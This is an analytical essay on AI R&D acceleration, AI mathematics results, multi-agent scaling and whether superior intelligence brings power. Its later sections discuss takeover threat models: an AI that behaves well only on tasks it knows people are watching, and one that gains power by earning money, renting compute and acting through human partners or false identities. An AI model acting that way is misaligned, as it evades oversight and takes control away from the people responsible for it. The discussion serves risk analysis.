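Measuring Anthropic's progress directly avoids some of these problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying the company's internal data. The team saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

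The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

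The 1.9 estimate depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 from a smaller set, and adding three unreleased models that finished training between July and October raised the figure. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

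The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different argument. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Treating Mythos as such a jump makes the rest of the line less steep. His reading is reasonable, because a few models determine the recent slope, and it still implies that progress is 40% faster than before.

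### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

An AI company can speed up for reasons other than its use of AI. Growth in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, when agents could do little research of any kind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links that rise to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which people invented.

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing the computing power used for training faster than before. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which is consistent with AI having helped. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes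 probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this estimate means that Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI help, instead of twice. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. Rodriguez says that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, though under human supervision.

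Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement for the figure, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

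Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different division of the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas would buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

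If AI doubles the amount of research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If computing power for research doubles too, progress becomes twice as fast, and the added computing power accounts for nearly half of the speedup. On this account, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50%. Tadepalli, an economist, checked the acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that it had happened.

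The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because agents had made them more useful, AI was still an indirect cause. But only Tadepalli's calculation estimates the speed-up if the company could not get the chips, and that speed-up is much smaller.

By the same formula, twelve times as much labour with the same computing power would make software progress 3.9 times as fast, so even if an answer of 12 in the staff polls were correct, the company would not be moving twelve times as fast. The remaining gap suggests that the staff's answers were also too high. Redwood Research had raised this doubt about the March poll in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked Anthropic to state precisely what its leaders believed about the speed-up and why.

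Anthropic had set a warning threshold of AI letting it make two years' progress in one, and said in its August risk report that it had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that the private figures gave a speedup of 1.97, just short of two, and that Anthropic has since stated in a filing to go public that it has crossed the threshold.

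### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions of the next token. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

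*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

Part of the contrast comes from how slow the earlier years were. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's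 chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, and it also falls over time.

A fall in loss also does not show that AI caused it. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with automation playing a smaller part. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version, in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of underused chips took effect almost at once. If so, loss will stop falling so steeply once that backlog is used up.

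That explanation fits what OpenAI says, and it makes the sevenfold figure poor evidence of a loop so far. Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In mathematics, OpenAI's models went from producing little of note to producing a run of major results after one upgrade, and he thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. This forecast rests on an analogy, which is strongest for simple ideas that people have merely missed. Pachocki admits that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

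### Is the loop too weak?

Naam, who compared benchmarks with real work and found agents far less reliable in practice, also doubts that AI can speed up its own development enough to cause an intelligence explosion. He accepts that a better model speeds up work on the next one, but estimates that this feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, summarises Naam's reasons: agents automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability brings a smaller gain in speed, and further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money.

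In September, Naam could also say there was no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment has since weakened that point for Anthropic, but not his argument as a whole. A company that goes from hardly using agents to using them everywhere gets a large one-off gain. An explosion requires the next model to bring another gain of that size, and the model after that to bring one sooner. A year of progress at double speed could be either a one-off gain or the start of a loop. The next two or three generations of models should show which it is. If progress stays at about twice its old rate, Naam will have been right about the loop despite being wrong about the speed-up.

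The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at research spending. According to Smith, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth model, this means a higher β, which moves AI research towards the column where each doubling takes longer.

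Rising costs matter because spending can't grow at its present rate for long. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. In the first nine months of the year, their spending was 2.3% of American GDP. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 18% in three years. Four of the five companies already spend more on investment than their operations bring in. AI revenue has so far grown even faster than investment, so lenders may keep funding the companies, but chips and power stations would still take just as long to build.

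A shortage of chips would directly affect the loop. With 50 times as much research labour but no more computing power, software progress would be 8.6 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. If computing power stays fixed, his labour exponent of 0.55 can also replace λ in the growth model. Each doubling would then take 0.97 times as long as the last, even with β at the favourable value of 0.5, so the loop would barely speed up. The formula may also overestimate progress, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If some questions can only be settled by training a large model, extra researchers won't be able to answer them sooner without more computing power.

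METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, computing power for experiments and data, and found no significant evidence that any of them would stop progress within 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study. Even if the conclusion is right, a year without a serious obstacle is enough time for further acceleration, but not for the whole series of doublings that an explosion involves.

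### Patel's case that AI research is like mathematics

Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks the sceptics underestimate how well suited AI is to AI research. He argues that in every field where a program can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field, since progress can be measured by a model's loss on text it has not seen, where lower is better. He also proposes tests that don't depend on any particular way of building AI, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a system trained only on texts up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

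Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that the hard part is deciding what to measure. Whatever target researchers define, a model may learn to meet it without becoming more intelligent, and fixing that later is expensive. Patel answers that good ideas in AI tend to improve results on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the same method now helps in many fields.

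Both examples support him, but they are successes picked out in hindsight. His comparison with mathematics is less certain when it comes to how easily results can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, however clever it is. A new training method may look good on a small model and fail on a large one, as happened in Anthropic's supervision project, and outsiders estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. Small experiments are plentiful and need little computing power, so AI should improve quickly at whatever they can reveal, but it gets far less practice on questions that need large runs.

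Wu also asks where the training data will come from. Patel has some evidence on this from a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public text collections from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because of better filtering and better artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both kinds of work without experts in law or biology, so automated researchers could take it over. But the study covered general text, so it is weaker evidence about the information an AI would need to learn how a hospital ward runs, much of which nobody has written down.

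Patel reckons that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person and never stops for nights or weekends, so one automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week. How much a large number of them could achieve together depends on how well they cooperate and on the chips available for their experiments. He expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. By Greenblatt's formula, that would take about 26 times as much labour without extra computing power, or roughly half of Patel's 50. The difficult condition is that AI must first become as good as the best people at the whole job, including choosing what to try.

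### Getting there without an explosion

Smith thinks the argument over whether there will be an intelligence explosion matters less than both sides believe. He points out that in three years AI went from unreliable addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and that nobody calls this an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at the same pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

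He also doubts that steady progress in AI would have steady effects. A technology often has little effect until it is worth adopting, and then changes an industry quickly, as electric power did in factories. An agent that completes 60% of a job may save its employer very little, while one that completes 99% may replace a department, even if the agents' ability rose smoothly between the two.

Smith's argument is a strong reply to anyone who rejects the larger argument only because an intelligence explosion seems unlikely. Premise 3 requires ability to spread beyond code, but it sets no deadline. If companies can build better models at today's pace and train them in one field after another, the premise will come true without a self-reinforcing loop. However, Smith's argument depends on that pace continuing, and the steady rise on the capabilities index has so far required steeply rising investment.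 If spending levels off before AI has taken over much of the research, even ordinary progress will slow.

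## What it means to outthink humans

Even if AI's abilities spread beyond code, premise 4 also requires the AI to outthink humans, and how hard that is depends on the test. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, while a system that was better than people at most tasks could take over most office jobs. An open contest, such as a lawsuit or a takeover battle, is a harder test because each side responds to the other, and a player who is better on average can still lose to an opponent who finds its one weakness.

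### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thought any of these could eventually build the others.

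*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. Unlike Bostrom's forms, which describe how a system gets ahead, this definition specifies whom it has to outperform. An AI that outperformed every individual lawyer, biologist and engineer would not qualify if a big company could still outperform it.

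Genewein and colleagues also explain why the number of AIs could matter even if models stopped improving. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold fall each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

No person or committee can beat a modern chess engine. It plays better and faster moves than a grandmaster, but it meets none of these definitions because it only plays chess.

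A thousand copies of an average programmer are harder to classify. They can finish a thousand separate repairs in about a thousandth of the time one copy would need, but none of them can fix a bug that requires an idea this programmer would never have. They also lack the specialists with different knowledge that a company of a thousand people has, so numbers alone don't make them a collective superintelligence.

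Patel describes a third case when he complains that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace his video editor. The editor has to remember what the client disliked last month and notice when a joke drags. A model that can't do these things isn't a superintelligence by either definition, however good its proofs are. It is still more significant than a chess engine, because scientists and engineers use mathematics in their work.

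A planner that thinks a hundred times faster than a person may still have to wait for experiments. If each experiment takes a week, faster thought barely shortens the research, but during each wait the planner can do almost two years' worth of human thinking about what to try next. Whether this helps depends on how much of the missing information it can work out by reasoning instead of experiment.

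### Four results in mathematics

Mathematics is the best place to look for quality of thinking, because a proof is either right or wrong, and speed alone can't explain a new proof that generations of experts failed to find. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

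A sceptic could still suspect that AI was searching where people had tired of searching. When Anthropic's Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed. He said in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are many polynomials, and that machines can check them easily while people can't. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, disagreed in a blog post that month, writing that brute force was highly unlikely to find this counterexample.

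Solving the Navier–Stokes problem required a long argument as well as an example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether motion that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

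OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) details what people did. Staff launched the agents on September 1, after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems, gave them the new result, and used Codex to pass the best insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

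OpenAI's agents and a rival team both relied on earlier human work, an unconventional approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. ChatSlide's *OpenAI Cracked Navier-Stokes* (2026) reports that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two the heroes of the story.

Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician and one of the two members of that rival team, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line, which would mean that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. In August, Claude had improved a bound on these zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic said it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

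Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and then guiding Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. They modelled their approach on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics but uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that by the end Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

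The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the partnership between mathematician and AI to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. It's unclear whether the AI would have found the proof alone or with a less skilled mathematician.

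People seem to have done least on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. In December an internal Claude model built an operator with no such subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the computer proof from scratch, and it passed three independent checkers.

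The models seem to have both patiently combined old ideas and found new ones. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The full proof looked completely different to him at first glance. James Maynard, also at Oxford, had said in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that Claude's August result seemed to supply a "new real idea". Even if every idea had been familiar, combining them when no one else could is a large part of what people mean by being smarter.

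Companies may announce only the problems that suit AI, so a list of successes can mislead. OpenAI tried all the open prize problems in September and moved its agents to the most promising one. But people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis for decades as the hardest test, and forecasters hadn't expected it to be solved. Understanding AI notes that superforecasters, people with exceptional prediction records, gave a 10% chance that even one more prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. On these questions AI, sometimes with an expert steering it, outthought the whole profession.

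### Forecasting

Predicting events requires judgement about politics, business and people, and leaves less room for formal proof. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Coming first among many entrants is partly luck, so comparing teams is more informative. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it had been 20 points.

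A tie with some of the best human forecasters meets a high standard, but it isn't superintelligence. The lack of change since spring could mean that AI has stalled near the human level, or that both teams already predict most of what anyone can. If a court ruling depends on one judge's mood, even a far better thinker will give odds close to 50%, so forecasting contests may not reveal a large advantage even if one exists. They also don't test strategy, since a central bank won't change its interest rate to defeat a bot's forecast.

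### Contests in which the other side responds

Computers have beaten the best people at chess, Go and poker, which are contests with fixed rules. Even in these games, a program that is better on average can have a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an opponent that researchers trained to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without playing Go well, by luring it into serious blunders, and human experts could learn the trick. A lawyer or general facing an AI would also have reason to look for such a trick, and would have far more places to look because real disputes have looser rules.

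Persuasion is the best-studied contest between AI and humans outside games. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When debaters had basic personal details about their opponents, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that didn't end in a tie. Without those details, it did about as well as people. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models can probably do better.

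*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports tests of 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a larger gain than came from tailoring messages to each person or using a larger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Both experiments measured short conversations with strangers who had little at stake, so they don't show whether an AI could win over a company's board, whose members can check the facts overnight and hire their own advisers.

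The evidence on negotiation is weaker still. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models, mostly small ones such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks that several agents had to complete together. They succeeded at 50–100% of survival tasks but 8–46% of trading tasks. On the tasks it failed, GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions chatting. These models were cooperating with one another, so the results show that small models struggle to coordinate but reveal little about how the strongest models would do against an experienced human negotiator.

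### What more agents add

In October, Naam argued that the data don't support the assumptions behind the hope that ten thousand copies of a model could outthink an organisation even if one copy can't. Many agents working in parallel get through a pile of separate problems sooner. In the experiments he reviewed, they helped much less with solving harder problems, and the gains shrank quickly or stopped.

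Naam contrasts this with models of the intelligence explosion. In one, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In another, doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. If output instead grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Naam thinks the returns from agents on hard problems may be weaker than any of these.

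Statistics explains part of this. Suppose agents work separately, a program scores their attempts, and only the best one counts. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ · a

where a is the highest value to expect among N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, measured a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8 for a small open model on a machine learning task with a maximum score of 100. By the formula, the best of 100 agents should score about 82, and the best of 10,000 about 98. The first hundredfold increase adds 30 points and the next adds 16. Extra copies only give the same ability more chances to get lucky.

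Agents that share their discoveries can do better than this, because cooperation raises the mean itself. On the same task, teams of ten with a common forum averaged 79.0. When the task was to turn a difficult mathematical proof into code that a computer can check, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. That gap counts against a strict reading of Naam's argument. But adding agents to a team soon stopped helping. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

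Microsoft researchers got a more favourable result from much larger groups of agents. In *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), agents had six hours to rebuild large programs without seeing the source code. They had no manager, so they claimed their own jobs and merged their own work. On five very hard programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the share of tests passed from 19.3% to 28.8%. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, a single agent passed 33.9%, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. The first seven doublings in group size added 17 points, and the last three added about four. The larger groups also used far more computing power in the same six hours, so the gain didn't come from cooperation alone.

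That caveat matters because The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that, on reasoning problems, a single agent with the same computing budget nearly always did at least as well as a team. The effect of teamwork also depends on the task. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments in which teamwork improved results by 81% on financial analysis, which can be split into parts, but made them 39% to 70% worse on planning in Minecraft, where each action changes the conditions for the next.

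Noam Brown, who works on cooperation between agents at OpenAI, credits the Navier–Stokes proof mostly to the strength of the underlying model. He gives the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, so the proof may be a weaker counterexample to Naam than it first appears. Brown had no evidence that the proof needed 10,000 agents, and said 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't run the comparison because of the expense.

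Using many agents may have sped up the work, while the insight came from the model itself. Toby Ord estimates that λ, the exponent that accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same range held for OpenAI's newer model, 10,000 agents would make progress roughly 100 to 630 times as fast as one. Their 88 hours would then equal roughly one to six years of work by a single agent.

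The returns could improve. Most experiments so far used models trained mainly to work alone, but OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. *s³* (2026) describes a method that gives every agent in a group the same team reward, so that they can learn to organise themselves. Naam himself says the data are thinner than he would like and that the conclusion may change.

### Which senses AI has reached

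AI has clearly outthought the best people at particular tasks, including mathematical questions that a large and talented community had worked on for decades. This is what Bostrom calls quality, though only within one field, and it means there is no general reason to think that human ability is a ceiling. AI is also often faster than people, but a speed superintelligence has to do everything a human mind can do. A model that writes code quickly but fails at most long, open-ended office work doesn't qualify.

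No system has come close to outthinking people at most tasks, let alone outperforming a large organisation. Using large groups of agents hasn't changed this, since they share the weaknesses of the model they run on. If companies keep improving the models, however, running many cheap copies will multiply what the models can do, and Naam's diminishing returns will limit this much less for work that divides easily. Many copies could share a hospital's paperwork, for example, but its plan for a new treatment may depend on one good idea.

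In open contests, AI has won at games with fixed rules and has matched or beaten ordinary people in short debates. Nobody has yet shown that a model can beat experienced people in a long dispute in which they study its habits and change their tactics. This is the largest gap in the evidence for the fourth premise, because someone trying to stop a dangerous system would be in that kind of dispute. Bots caught up with professional forecasters quickly, which is a good reason not to count on the gap lasting.

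## Whether better thinking brings power

Premise 5 is that outthinking humans brings power, which here means the ability to change outcomes even when others resist. The bots that matched professional forecasters have no influence over the events they predict, and someone who foresees a bank's collapse still needs money or authority to stop it. A satnav guides thousands of cars a day, but it has no power in this sense because any driver can ignore it. Power can also come from sources other than intelligence, such as an inheritance or the command of obedient soldiers.

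In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), Patel observes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve goals in many areas of life, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but he thinks people confuse seeking power with being brilliant at science and technology. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and solving harder problems doesn't earn anyone that legitimacy. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the usual commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outwit the world.

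His examples compare people, who differ much less in intelligence than a person and a superintelligence would. Trevithick also couldn't copy himself, as an AI could. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) adds that powerful people hire physicists to make up for the intelligence they lack, and that an AI could likewise hire people and other AIs. It concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. Patel's prediction supports premise 5 more than he suggests, since an automated company that beat all its rivals would be very powerful even if it never broke a law.

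### Power from tools and institutions

The best-known case against the premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that human biology has barely changed since prehistory, yet modern people can alter the climate, so the difference must come from knowledge, tools and large organisations. AI, to them, is another tool that makes its users more powerful as it improves, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI.

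*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by construction, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov championed teams of one person and one computer after he lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997. For years these teams could beat a computer alone. By about 2013 the person had nothing left to contribute, but the team was still as strong as ever because of the computer.

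Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' advantage at chess to speed, and expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. They think chance limits everyone in forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, and that trained humans are already near the limit. The tie between bots and professional forecasters fits that prediction so far. The persuasion experiments hardly test it, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a short debate. But the claim that trained humans are near the limit looks weak as a general rule. Predictions of protein structure had stuck at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, and mathematicians weren't near any limit either. An AI could also gain power without being more persuasive than the best human, since it could hold a million conversations at once.

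Their argument about adoption is stronger. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the changes people make in how they work. Methods can advance quickly while products and working habits lag by decades. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, because one company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was too late.

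Even programmers, who adopted AI unusually fast, have kept their jobs. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) cites a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Coding agents make writing code faster, but somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for the result.

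People also decide what an AI can access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to gain access only after proving reliable in less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They reject requiring human approval for every action, because the approver would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer controls used in other branches of engineering, such as audits, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires.

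### Why people might hand over access

Hospitals and courts are among the most cautious users of any technology. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, though few hospitals had bought an AI system for that purpose. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, already use their own newest models, and need no one else's permission to do so.

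Most of these figures concern advice, which a doctor can reject. But the more often advice proves good, the less reason people have to check it, and Claude Code's users check fewer steps in advance as they gain experience. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the careful one, Waymo, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its project. This argument works well for crashes, which everyone can see, but a good record is much weaker evidence about a system that can tell which tasks people are watching.

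An AI that planned better than people could also build up power through ordinary transactions. It might earn money from programming, rent computers with it, and pay people to sign contracts or move equipment. Each step would need someone's agreement, but none of them would have to know about the others. Banks and employers check identities, and an AI has no legal right to own anything, so at present it would need a human partner or a false identity. This would be less of an obstacle for an AI that was better at planning and persuasion.

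### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk, a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They all agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the results would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years. They don't expect this to happen, because they think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world and could not be developed in a laboratory.

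Both sides also said that nobody has found a way to make AI reliably do what people intend. They would keep today's AI from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and would never give a system enough power to cause a catastrophe if its aims turned out to be wrong. They disagree about what would happen if a system became much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor trust controls outside the model, while *AI 2027* predicts that these will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

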